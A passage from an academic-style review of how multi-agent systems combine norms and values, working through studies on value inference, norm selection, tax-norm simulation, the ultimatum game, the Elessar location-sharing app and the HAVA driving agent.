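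In the road simulation, the program was least accurate at inferring the weights of a driver who gave 0 to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. It inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, but still reproduced the driver's choice of routes perfectly. Fast routes on these roads also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares only about time and comfort behaves like one who also cares about the environment. Observing more trips on these roads would not distinguish the two. The error would matter if the driver bought a car that used much more fuel at high speed, because an agent with the inferred weights might then choose slower roads than the driver wanted.

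People also order values differently. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, model a society as several groups that share one grounding but have their own weights. Because using fewer groups makes the model simpler but using more fits individuals better, their program searches for a compromise in which the groups fit their members well and differ clearly from one another. They applied it to real data on people's train journey choices. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to sequences of decisions and learn a way of acting for each group.

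An agent with such a model can serve a new user without learning everything from scratch, provided that it can tell which group the user belongs to. The model does not determine what the agent should do when its action affects members of two groups. The model also depends on the shared grounding. Some people take fairness to mean an equal division of work, and others a balance between what each person gives and receives. If two housemates disagree in this way, they will still want different things even if the model gives fairness the same weight for both. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think a shared grounding is realistic in some domains, such as medicine, but accept that it may not exist in a multicultural society.

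Priorities can also change with context. A driver may generally prefer efficiency but put sustainability first in a densely populated area. A single set of weights averages the two situations and may be wrong in both. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning separate weights for each context, with explicit rules for when each set applies. This would keep the model easy to interpret, but the agent would have to learn the boundaries between contexts as well as the weights.

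### When a partial model is enough

An agent can act before it resolves all this uncertainty. It could keep every ordering that fits the evidence and check whether the same plan is best under all of them. In the route example, suppose the evidence shows only that efficiency counts between one and two times as much as sustainability. The highway is best under every weighting in that range, so the agent can take it. If the range runs from two to three, the best route depends on the weighting, and the agent can ask the user about this one choice. A household robot that makes the same few kinds of decision every day might soon need to ask its user very little.

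This works only if the orderings the agent considers include the true one and the grounding is roughly right. It fails when a value is missing from the agent's list, as property is missing from the care robot's. Stealing the dinner then ranks above buying it under every weighting that gives money any weight, and learning more about the user's weights would not help.

GenEth's treatment of contradictions can reveal such a gap. Suppose an ethicist judges that the robot should buy the cheaper of two identical meals, but should not save the same amount by taking the neighbour's meal. The two cases score the same on the robot's four values but receive opposite verdicts, so the ethicist would have to add a feature such as respect for property. The robot cannot find this contradiction by examining its own values, so someone has to present it with a case that involves the neighbour's property.

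## Can the values go into the norms instead of the agents?

A designer who has thought of the neighbour's property could weigh it against the user's savings once, conclude that robots must not take other people's food, and give the robot only that norm, without adding property to its values. On this middle position, people or institutions reason about values when they choose the norms, and the agents only follow the norms. Chopra and Singh leave the choice of norms to deliberation among stakeholders, but other researchers have tried to calculate which norms best serve a set of values.

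In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) give a practical reason for putting values into the norms. Agents that share an environment often come from different developers, and whoever runs the environment cannot see how they reason. An online marketplace, for example, cannot give values to its customers' software, but it can set the rules for trading.

### Selecting norms from a list

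Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, start with a list of candidate norms and select the best set. Their example is border control at an airport, with five candidates:

1. All passengers may cross the border without doing anything further.
2. All passengers must register their passports.
3. All passengers must fill in a form.
4. Local passengers must fill in a form.
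5. Visitors must fill in a form.

The set must not contain norms that exclude each other (norm 1 excludes norms 2 and 3), norms that can replace each other (norms 2 and 3), or a general norm together with one of its special cases (norm 3 with norm 4 or 5). It also must not contain both norms 4 and 5, which together amount to norm 3.

The society ranks its values, here free movement above safety, and the program converts the ranking into numbers. The worth of a value is a random number between 0 and 1 plus the worth of the values directly below it. If the program draws 0.4 for safety and 0.5 for free movement, safety is worth 0.4 and free movement 0.9. Each norm also has a support rate for each value, from −1 if it fully demotes the value to 1 if it fully promotes it. The program looks for the permitted set with the highest total:

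```
value support of a set = Σ (norm's support rate for v) × (worth of v)
                         (summed over all norms in the set and all values v)
```

The method can also take into account the cost of the norms and how many of the candidates they represent. The problem is NP-hard, but standard software solved random problems with 5,000 norms in a median of 227 seconds, compared with 199 seconds without values. Serramia and colleagues suggest using the method on a French website where citizens' consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017.

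For the airport, Serramia and colleagues report two equally good sets of norms. Both allow free passage, but the first adds a form for locals and the second adds a form for visitors. They also state that forms fully demote free movement and that free passage fully demotes safety. With the numbers above, free passage alone scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and adding a form for locals reduces the total to 0. The reported sets are best only if the program counts promotions and ignores demotions. The first set also contradicts itself, because it lets locals cross without doing anything further but requires them to fill in a form. The program cannot detect this conflict because nobody listed norms 1 and 4 as excluding each other.

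Adding up the scores can also favour a value that many norms support over the value people rank highest, as Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) point out in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*. Suppose the choice is between one norm that promotes only free movement and two norms that each promote only safety. Free movement wins by 0.9 to 0.8. But if the program had drawn 0.5 for safety and 0.4 for free movement, free movement would still be worth 0.9 and the two safety norms would win with 1.0. The society's ranking is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the random draw. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020) works from the ranking of values instead of a sum.

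The support rates are harder to justify than the ranking. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* observes that researchers often use such rates without defining them mathematically. A rate of 1 for safety means that somebody believes forms make a border safer, and the selection method does not test that belief. Choosing norms by values therefore still requires value grounding, but for a list of norms instead of everything an agent might do.

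### Measuring what norms lead to

Montes and Sierra replace the support rates with simulation. In their view, a norm promotes a value only to the extent that its consequences do. They developed the method further in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022). The designer describes the possible states of the society and writes norms with adjustable parameters, such as a tax rate. For each value, the designer also writes a function that scores any state from −1 to 1. The program then simulates the society many times under one version of the norms:

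```
alignment of norms N with value v  =  average score for v of the final state,
                                      over many simulated runs under N
```

Finally, it searches for the parameters with the highest alignment.

The example is a society of 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade tax. Each agent starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100, and the model divides the agents into five equal groups from poorest to richest. Every round, the government taxes each group at a rate set for that group. If it catches an evader, the evader pays the tax plus a fine, set as a percentage of that tax. The collected money grows by 5%, and the government then returns all of it to the agents, with a set share for each group. Four norms determine the tax rates, the shares, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%) and the fine (at most 100%).

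The two values are equality and fairness. Montes and Sierra measure equality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one agent has everything. They take fairness to mean that evaders end up poor:

```
Gini index = (Σ |xi − xj| over all agents i and j) / (2 × 200² × average wealth)
equality   = 1 − 2 × Gini index
fairness   = 2 × (proportion of evaders who are in the poorest group) − 1
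```

Here *xi* is the wealth of agent *i*. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random sets of parameters, combines the most successful ones into new sets, and repeats. It scores each set on 500 simulated runs of ten rounds. Montes and Sierra ran it for each value separately and for two compromises, one based on the product of the two scores and one on the lower of the two alignments:

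| Search target | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest (%) | Chance of catching | Fine | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (no taxes) | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| product | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
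| lower alignment | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The equality norms reduce the Gini index from 0.33 to about 0.03, but most of the evaders become the richest agents in the society. The fairness norms put about 97% of the evaders in the poorest group. Uncaught evaders rise into the two richest groups, so the fairness norms work mainly by taxing those groups heavily and giving much of the money to the middle. This also impoverishes many agents who paid their taxes. Few people would call this tax code fair, but the designer defined fairness only by what happens to evaders, so the harm to honest agents does not lower the score and the search could not select against it.

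To check which norms matter, Montes and Sierra start with no regulation, introduce the four norms one at a time in every possible order, and average how much each one raises the alignment. This average is the norm's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. In the equality system, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the total improvement of 0.61 and the fine for only 0.01. In the fairness system, the shares, the chance of catching evaders and the fine each contribute between 0.41 and 0.46, and the tax rates contribute 0.19. A designer who saw that the shares mattered as much as the fine might ask whether punishing the evaders also left other people with less money.

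### Choosing between the values

None of the four tax codes beats another on both values, so somebody has to choose between them. The last two have fairly similar scores, but they affect people very differently. Under one, the second-richest group pays 65% of its wealth in each round and receives 35% of the fund. Under the other, it pays 33% and receives 16%. The seemingly technical choice between maximising the product of the two alignments and maximising the lower one determines which of these codes the society gets. Murukannaiah and colleagues' "ethical posture" is a choice of the same kind.

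Riad and colleagues extended the tax example to more values and to groups that hold different ones. They use a program to search for norms where any alternative that does better on one value does worse on another. They assume that the government knows every group's values, that these values never change, and that all of them have equal priority, which is itself a moral choice.

Making the trade-off in the norms rather than inside each agent has an advantage, because citizens can read a tax code and object to it. They would find it much harder to discover and dispute the weights in 200 separate programs.

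### When people respond to the norms

The simulated agents never decide whether to pay. Ten always evade and 190 always comply, whatever the norms are. Suppose instead that they compared the tax with the expected penalty, as the train agent compares the ticket price with the expected fine. An evader pays nothing unless caught, so its average payment as a proportion of the tax due is at most

```
chance of catching × (1 + fine)
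```

This is 0.44 × 1.61, or 71%, under the equality norms, 70% under the fairness norms, 55% under the norms based on the product and 83% under those based on the lower alignment. Evading is therefore cheaper in every case. Even the strictest norms allowed in the search, with a 50% chance of catching evaders and a 100% fine, only make evading cost as much as paying on average. Under the fairness norms, an agent that looked further ahead might still pay, since evaders who reach the poorest group tend to stay there. Under the equality norms, it would have little reason to pay, because most evaders end up richest.

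If all 200 agents evaded, 20% of the evaders would be in the poorest group under any norms, so the fairness score would always be −0.6. Wealth would probably become less equal under the equality norms, because chance would determine who paid in each round. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on who is in the society and how they reason, and designers can use their method to simulate agents that make decisions. But the designers would have to predict those decisions, including ways of avoiding tax that are not yet in the model.

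A government could repeat the search whenever the population changed, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters, since every candidate requires hundreds of simulated runs. Some programs instead create or revise norms while a system is running. Alcaraz describes one called IRON, which looks for a small set of norms that are effective and necessary for coordination. Alcaraz also reports a proof that finding a minimal revision of conditional norms is NP-complete. Norms can also coordinate agents well without promoting a value, as when a tax system runs without conflict but makes honest people poor.

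### Agents that negotiate their norms

Montes and Sierra later proposed letting the agents choose the norms themselves. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) argue that a human designer should decide what the values mean, and the agents should then agree on norms that promote them. The designer expresses each value as a lasting goal that the agent can satisfy to different degrees. The goal depends on the context, so gender equality might mean equal pay at work and an even division of chores at home.

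A longer manuscript with the same title, *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, explains how an agent would judge a proposed norm:

1. It models the society under the new norm as a game, in which each agent's best action depends on what the others do.
2. It predicts how the agents will act and what outcome will follow.
3. It scores that outcome on each of its values.
4. It compares the scores with its own priorities, and supports or opposes the norm accordingly.

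The agents then bargain until they agree. This could adapt norms to a changing population faster than a designer could, but it gives up the simplicity of the middle position, because each agent needs its own list of values, with a grounding and priorities, and a model of how others will behave. According to the manuscript, agents with very different values may agree on nothing, and the result may favour those with more bargaining power. Montes and colleagues did not build or test such a society.

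Some of the negotiation works in practice. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent that negotiates norms with people by exchanging offers. In its hospital example, the administration puts patient safety first, the legal department puts privacy first, and a government agency puts national security first. The agent uses knowledge of how norms affect these values to revise the norms in its next offer. For instance, written consent protects privacy better than spoken consent, but spoken consent is better for safety because doctors can obtain it faster in an emergency. In an experiment with human participants, the agent reached agreements faster than a baseline strategy did, and those agreements served the negotiating parties' interests better. The hospital example has no negotiator for the patients, although the norms determine who may see their records.

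### Value-norm equilibrium

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, propose adjusting both norms and values continually. A sociotechnical system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms and its members' values are aligned, so that members can act on their values without breaking the norms. A member here is a person or organisation together with the software agent that acts for it. Ajmeri and colleagues distinguish several kinds of misalignment, mostly with examples from a pandemic:

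| What is out of line | Example |
|---|---|
| a member's action and own values | someone gets vaccinated despite religious objections |
| a member's action and a norm | someone does not wear a mask |
| a member's values and a norm | vaccination is mandatory for someone whose values oppose it |
| a member's values and society's values | a lung patient works with people who do not wear masks |
| a norm and society's values | a vaccination requirement remains after the pandemic ends |
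| a norm and society's behaviour | most passengers ignore a strict mask norm |

Two processes are supposed to restore the equilibrium. In norm revision, the organisation changes its norms, for example by altering their conditions, sanctions or priorities. In value reflection, members reconsider how they rank their values or how strongly they hold them, or become aware of a preference they had not recognised. A software agent might start value reflection after repeatedly failing to find an action that satisfies both its values and the norms, and would consult its user when necessary.

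The proposal is a research agenda, and Ajmeri and colleagues report no experiments. Nobody yet has a common way to represent norms and values, a measure of how well they align, or a theory of how much misalignment should trigger a change. It is also unclear how fast norms should change, since they become irrelevant if they change too slowly and people cannot coordinate if they change too quickly.

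Equilibrium also does not guarantee moral action, since a slaveholding society could come close to it if nobody counted the values of the enslaved. Value reflection could make matters worse, because a society can remove a misalignment by persuading people to accept a bad norm. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures that account for minority values and distinguish people who have accepted a norm from those who obey out of fear. They also say that a system can function well when only near equilibrium, and that some disobedience may be desirable.

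Repeated violations and complaints suggest that a norm no longer fits people's values, though a single violation may mean little. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that members deliberately test a norm with small, low-risk violations and explain their reasons. Agents that only follow norms would provide none of this evidence. If software applied the vaccination requirement at every entrance, compliance would be perfect both during the pandemic and years after it. Having agents ask for clarification when no norm applies would not help, because the outdated norm still covers the case. People who were turned away could complain, but the organisation would have to listen to them to notice the problem, since its compliance figures would still be perfect.

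## Do agents that use both norms and values behave better?

An agent with both norms and values might avoid two kinds of failure. Its values could help it recognise that a vaccination rule is no longer needed after the pandemic, and its norms could stop it from taking a neighbour's dinner even if none of its values rules that out. Researchers have built several agents of this kind and compared some of them with simpler ones.

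Agents that use both norms and values generally do better, but the studies measure resemblance to people or the satisfaction of simulated users, and neither is the same as acting morally. Compliance rates, which Ajmeri and colleagues list among the usual measures for norms, also do not show how far the norms promote anyone's values.

### Norms as a filter or as part of a score

An agent can combine norms and values by using norms to filter its options and values to choose among the rest. Yan and colleagues describe an architecture called NoA, whose agents do the filtering by excluding every action that would violate a norm they have adopted. According to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), these agents always comply because they have no goals or values of their own that could conflict with the norms. They would still always comply if values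 were added in this way, because the values would only rank the actions that had passed the filter.

The alternative is to combine norms and values in one score, so that an agent can break a norm when enough is at stake. The designer then has to decide how large the penalty for breaking each norm should be. As with the care robot's honesty, a penalty that deters theft when the user is well off may be too small when the user is short of money.

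A filter prevents the violation in both cases, but it also blocks justified violations and leaves nothing to choose from when every option breaks some norm. A designer could therefore filter out options that break the most serious norms and count violations of the other norms in the score.

### Adding values to a normative BDI agent

Jazon Szabo, Jose Such and Natalia Criado added values to an existing norm-aware BDI architecture in *Understanding the Role of Values and Norms in Practical Reasoning*. The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI describes their aim as exploring how agents can reason about a society's norms in a value-aligned way (*Paper by Jason Szabo on importance of values and norms*, 2020).

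Szabo and colleagues' agent keeps different kinds of information in separate "contexts", such as one each for beliefs, desires and intentions. Each context has its own statements and its own logic, and "bridge rules" carry conclusions from one context to another. Szabo and colleagues add a context for values, which contains statements about how far a state of affairs promotes or demotes a value. They use some of Schwartz's ten values.

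Suppose an agent is late for a presentation at work and has no train ticket. With suitable bridge rules, it could decide as follows.

1. The belief context contains the belief that the agent is about to board a train, and that buying a ticket would make it miss that train.
2. A bridge rule combines this belief with the ticket norm and concludes that the obligation to have a ticket now applies.
3. Another rule turns the obligation into a desire to have a ticket, alongside the existing desire to arrive on time.
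4. The value context contains the statements that paying promotes conformity and that missing the presentation demotes achievement. A rule strengthens or weakens each desire accordingly.
5. The agent compares the available plans by the desires they satisfy, and the best one becomes an intention.

With these rules, the agent may ride without a ticket if its user ranks achievement far above conformity. The designer could instead write a bridge rule that discards any plan that breaks the norm, and the agent would then buy the ticket and arrive late. The same contexts can therefore be used either to filter plans or to give each plan a single score. Adding a context for values does not determine which method the agent uses or whose values it serves.

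### Values and norms in the ultimatum game

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, tested whether agents with values, norms or both behave like people. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people sometimes reject offers as high as 40% of the total.

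The researchers simulated 32 players at a time, half of them proposers, with 1,000 units of money to divide in each game. They compared three basic kinds of agent:

- Value agents weigh wealth against fairness. More money means more wealth, and an equal split is the fairest outcome. Rejecting an offer counts as completely fair but brings no wealth. Agents differ in their weights, which never change.
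- Norm agents do what they think the other player expects. A responder averages the demands it has seen and rejects anything higher. A proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted.
- Money-seeking agents learn by trial and error which demands and replies earn them the most.

These norms are expectations that agents infer from one another's behaviour. Unlike the ticket norm, they are unwritten and carry no fine.

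The human data came from five earlier studies with 5,950 demands and replies. For the first comparison, Mercuur and colleagues let the simulated players interact until their behaviour settled, then compared it with people's first round:

| Players | Average demand | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| people (95% confidence interval) | 562 (547–576) | 81% (76–85%) |
| value agents | 561 | 82% |
| money-seeking agents | 551 | 60% |
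| norm agents | 494 | 50% |

The value agents match people very closely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Mercuur and colleagues tried many settings for the average and spread of the agents' weights, and kept the pair that came closest to the two human averages. With two adjustable numbers and two targets, a good fit is not very surprising. The norm agents' failure is more informative, because no starting behaviour that the researchers tried brought their acceptance rate near the human one.

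In the fourth model, some players always followed their values and the others always followed norms, so no single agent used both. This split was based on psychological evidence that people differ in whether they act mainly on values or on norms. In the first-round test, the mixture did no better than value agents alone. It could match the human demands when up to half the players followed norms, but it matched the human acceptance rate only when few did.

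The mixture had an advantage when the game was repeated. People's demands rise slightly over ten rounds, and value agents cannot reproduce this because they never learn. Norm agents that started with human first-round behaviour followed the rise well. But their acceptance rate fell to about half after one round, because each responder took the first demand it saw as its limit and about half of the next demands were higher. With around ten norm agents and 22 value agents, most averages stayed within the human range, though no mixture matched people in every round.

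Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep agents' behaviour stable while norms let it change, and that this change can be towards human behaviour or away from it. Norms made the agents behave more like people in the repeated game but less like people in the first-round test. The researchers warn that AI systems could likewise start from norms that people accept and still drift towards behaviour that people reject.

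Mercuur and colleagues wanted to build a social simulation, and resemblance to people is the right standard for that. But these results don't show that the mixed population acts more morally. An agent that always proposed an equal split would demand 500, which is outside the human range, so it would fail the test because it is fairer than people are.

### One agent that weighs both

A follow-up by some of the same researchers put values and norms into a single agent. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, gave each proposer a weight for its own values and let it average two demands:

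```
demand = weight × (demand its values favour)
         + (1 − weight) × (demand the norm suggests)
```

Suppose a proposer, Ana, gives wealth and fairness equal importance. The researchers' formula gives 525 as the demand that best fits her values. (This figure uses the 2019 version of the fairness term, which the follow-up misprints.) Ana has seen a demand of 600 accepted and one of 700 rejected, so the norm is 650. If her values have a weight of 0.6, she demands 0.6 × 525 + 0.4 × 650 = 575.

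Averaging works here because a demand can take any value between two others. It would work badly for many moral norms. A robot either steals a dinner or does not, and a car that averaged between keeping left and keeping right would drive down the middle of the road.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a program could infer an agent's priorities from its play. This is difficult because agents with different priorities can make the same demands. A second proposer, Ben, cares more about fairness, so his values favour an equal split of 500, and he gives values and norms a weight of 0.5 each. After seeing the same replies as Ana, he also demands 575. If the responder accepts, the norm stays at 650 and both demand 575 again. If the responder rejects, the norm falls to about 588. Ana then demands 550 and Ben 544, so the program can tell them apart.

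In 100 simulated games of 20 rounds, the program tried every combination of priorities in steps of 0.01. With fewer than four rounds to learn from, an average of about 69 combinations fit the behaviour equally well. Even with ten rounds, the program found a unique answer only 57% of the time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues then let it ask questions such as "What would you demand if your opponent had rejected your offer in round 3?" An average of 1.8 questions raised the share of unique answers to 84%. Playing on as the responder and choosing more revealing replies raised the share to 87% but took about eight extra rounds.

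These conditions were favourable, because the program knew the exact formula behind every demand and had only two unknown numbers to find. The researchers did not test it on people, who may not follow such a formula and may find it hard to imagine what they would have done in round 3. An agent serving a real user would probably be left with more ambiguity, at least if it did not ask questions.

The agents with both values and norms also drifted away from human behaviour. In the first round, they demanded 558 on average and people demanded 562. By the tenth round, the agents demanded 647 and people 584. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues still consider the overall match fairly close.

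### Weighing several people's values

The players in these games consider only their own priorities, but an agent's decision often affects people it does not work for. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) present an agent that takes those people's values into account. They regard compliance with norms as a weak standard because an action can be legitimate and still be unfair to someone.

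Their example is an app that shares its user's location. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to share his location with her when he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who forbids him to reveal Harold's location publicly. The app can share their location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

For each option, the app has a number for how well it serves each value of each person. Compliance with norms and the likely sanctions affect these numbers, so norms enter the score and do not act as a filter. The app then calculates what each option loses compared with the best one available:

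```
loss on a value = weight × (best − this option) / (best − worst)

score = k × (total loss) + (1 − k) × (largest single loss)
```

Before using the second formula, it rescales the total losses and the largest losses so that the best option gets 0 and the worst gets 1. The setting *k* determines how much the total matters compared with the largest loss. Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, Frank's pleasure and recognition have 2 each, and every other value has 1. With *k* at 0.5, the results are as follows:

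| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | Total | Largest single loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| only Grace | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | **0.17** |

The app chooses the option with the lowest score, so it shares the location only with Grace, which keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's prohibition. But this result depends on the settings, and if *k* were above 0.75, the app would share the location with everyone and break the prohibition. A filter would have excluded that option under any settings, and the app would then have used the values to choose between sharing with Grace alone and sharing with the common friends.

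The formula also treats fairness in a questionable way, because it considers a person's largest loss on a single value rather than their total loss. Ajmeri and colleagues follow the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society improves the position of its worst-off members, and they describe this largest loss as an individual's worst-case regret. If the app first added up each person's losses, the worst-off person would be Frank, with a loss of 5, when Frank shares only with Grace, and Harold, with a loss of 4, when Frank shares with everyone. The app would then share with everyone.

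Another problem is that dividing by the difference between best and worst removes the size of the effect. Harold's loss would still be 4 even if public sharing reduced his privacy only slightly.

### The Elessar simulation

To test the method, the researchers surveyed 58 university students about their attitudes to privacy and whom they would share their location with in eight situations, such as studying in a library or visiting a bar with a fake ID. They then simulated 580 app users with these preferences, moving between the eight places for 2,000 steps, and ran each simulation three times. They compared Elessar with three other strategies:

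| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| follow the user's own values only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| share as little as possible | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| follow the majority's choice | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Higher figures are better on every measure, and fairness is higher when the gap between the best-off and worst-off users is smaller. Elessar's average is only about 2% above that of majority choice, but its worst outcomes are much less bad. This held when most of the simulated users were cautious about privacy and when most were moderately careful. When most were relaxed about privacy, majority choice had a very slightly higher average, but Elessar was still the fairest.

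The simulation gives good reason to consider everyone's values when a decision affects several people. It provides little evidence about whether agents also need norms, because all four strategies base their choices on value preferences and none follows norms alone. Ajmeri and colleagues argue, against Cranefield and colleagues, that an agent without norms would need a complete understanding of values to make morally correct decisions, but their experiment does not test this.

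The researchers also built their own assumptions into the simulated users. They chose the numbers that represent each user's satisfaction, and assumed that satisfaction falls as the app departs from the user's preferred policy. On those numbers, a method designed to avoid large losses produced fewer of them. Real users might react differently, especially if they discovered that the app had broken a promise to get a higher score. The survey sample was also small and 81% male.

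### Written rules and learned norms

In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that uses both written rules for law and safety and social norms that it learns from examples of behaviour. They compared it with versions that had only the rules or only the social norms. HAVA is a reinforcement learner, not a BDI agent, so it has no explicit beliefs or library of plans, and it has no explicit values either.

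The written rules act as a filter. If the agent chooses a forbidden action, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead. The learned norms affect the agent's rewards through a "reputation" between 0 and 1:

```
new reputation = the smaller of
                   w + α × (e^w − 1) + 0.001
                   how well the latest action fits the norms (0 to 1)

reward received = reputation × reward           (for a positive reward)
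                  (2 − reputation) × reward     (for a negative reward)
```

Here *w* is the current reputation and *α* is the speed of forgiveness. A serious violation reduces the reputation to 0 at once, and the agent needs a run of compliant actions to restore it. Until then, the agent receives smaller rewards and larger penalties.

Varys and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the agent should reach a goal without walking on the lawn. The agent earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every other step. They compare the total reward for three routes, with later rewards counting slightly less:

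| Compliant steps needed to restore reputation | Worst route across the lawn | Milder route across the lawn | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **86** | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | **75** | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | **67** |

When forgiveness is quick, the agent crosses the lawn because its reputation recovers before it collects the main reward. In this grid, how much the agent loses by breaking the norm depends on how soon afterwards it collects the reward, not on how much it damages the grass.

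In the main test, run in a traffic simulator, a car had to cross a junction as fast as it could while another vehicle had priority. The written rules covered safe driving, priority and a speed limit of 50 km/h, and the learned norms covered how drivers normally accelerate and brake.

| Driver | Time steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| simulated human drivers | 217–225 | wait for the other vehicle |
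| written rules only | about 150 | accelerates abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| learned norms only | about 160 | accelerates normally, then crosses without giving way |
| both, slow forgiveness | about 225 | waits, and drives like the simulated humans |
| both, faster forgiveness | about 200 | crosses too fast |

This design is more useful than Elessar's for judging a combination because it shows what the rules and the learned norms each contribute. The rules kept the car safe but allowed aggressive driving. The learned norms made it accelerate normally but did not make it give way, and they also led it to exceed the speed limit, as some of the drivers in its examples did.

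The resemblance to human driving deserves less weight because the "human" drivers were programs, built on the same driving model that supplied the safety rules. Varys and colleagues also tried three speeds of forgiveness, and only the slowest produced driving that a statistical test could not distinguish from the examples. They acknowledge that HAVA cannot tell considerate behaviour from antisocial behaviour if both are legal and occur in its examples.

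HAVA always puts its written rules above its learned norms, which is sensible when the rule is to give way at a junction. But if its rules also required it to keep to the left, it would wait behind a parked car on an empty road, no matter how many drivers it had seen go round. Its reputation would then fall because drivers do not normally wait.
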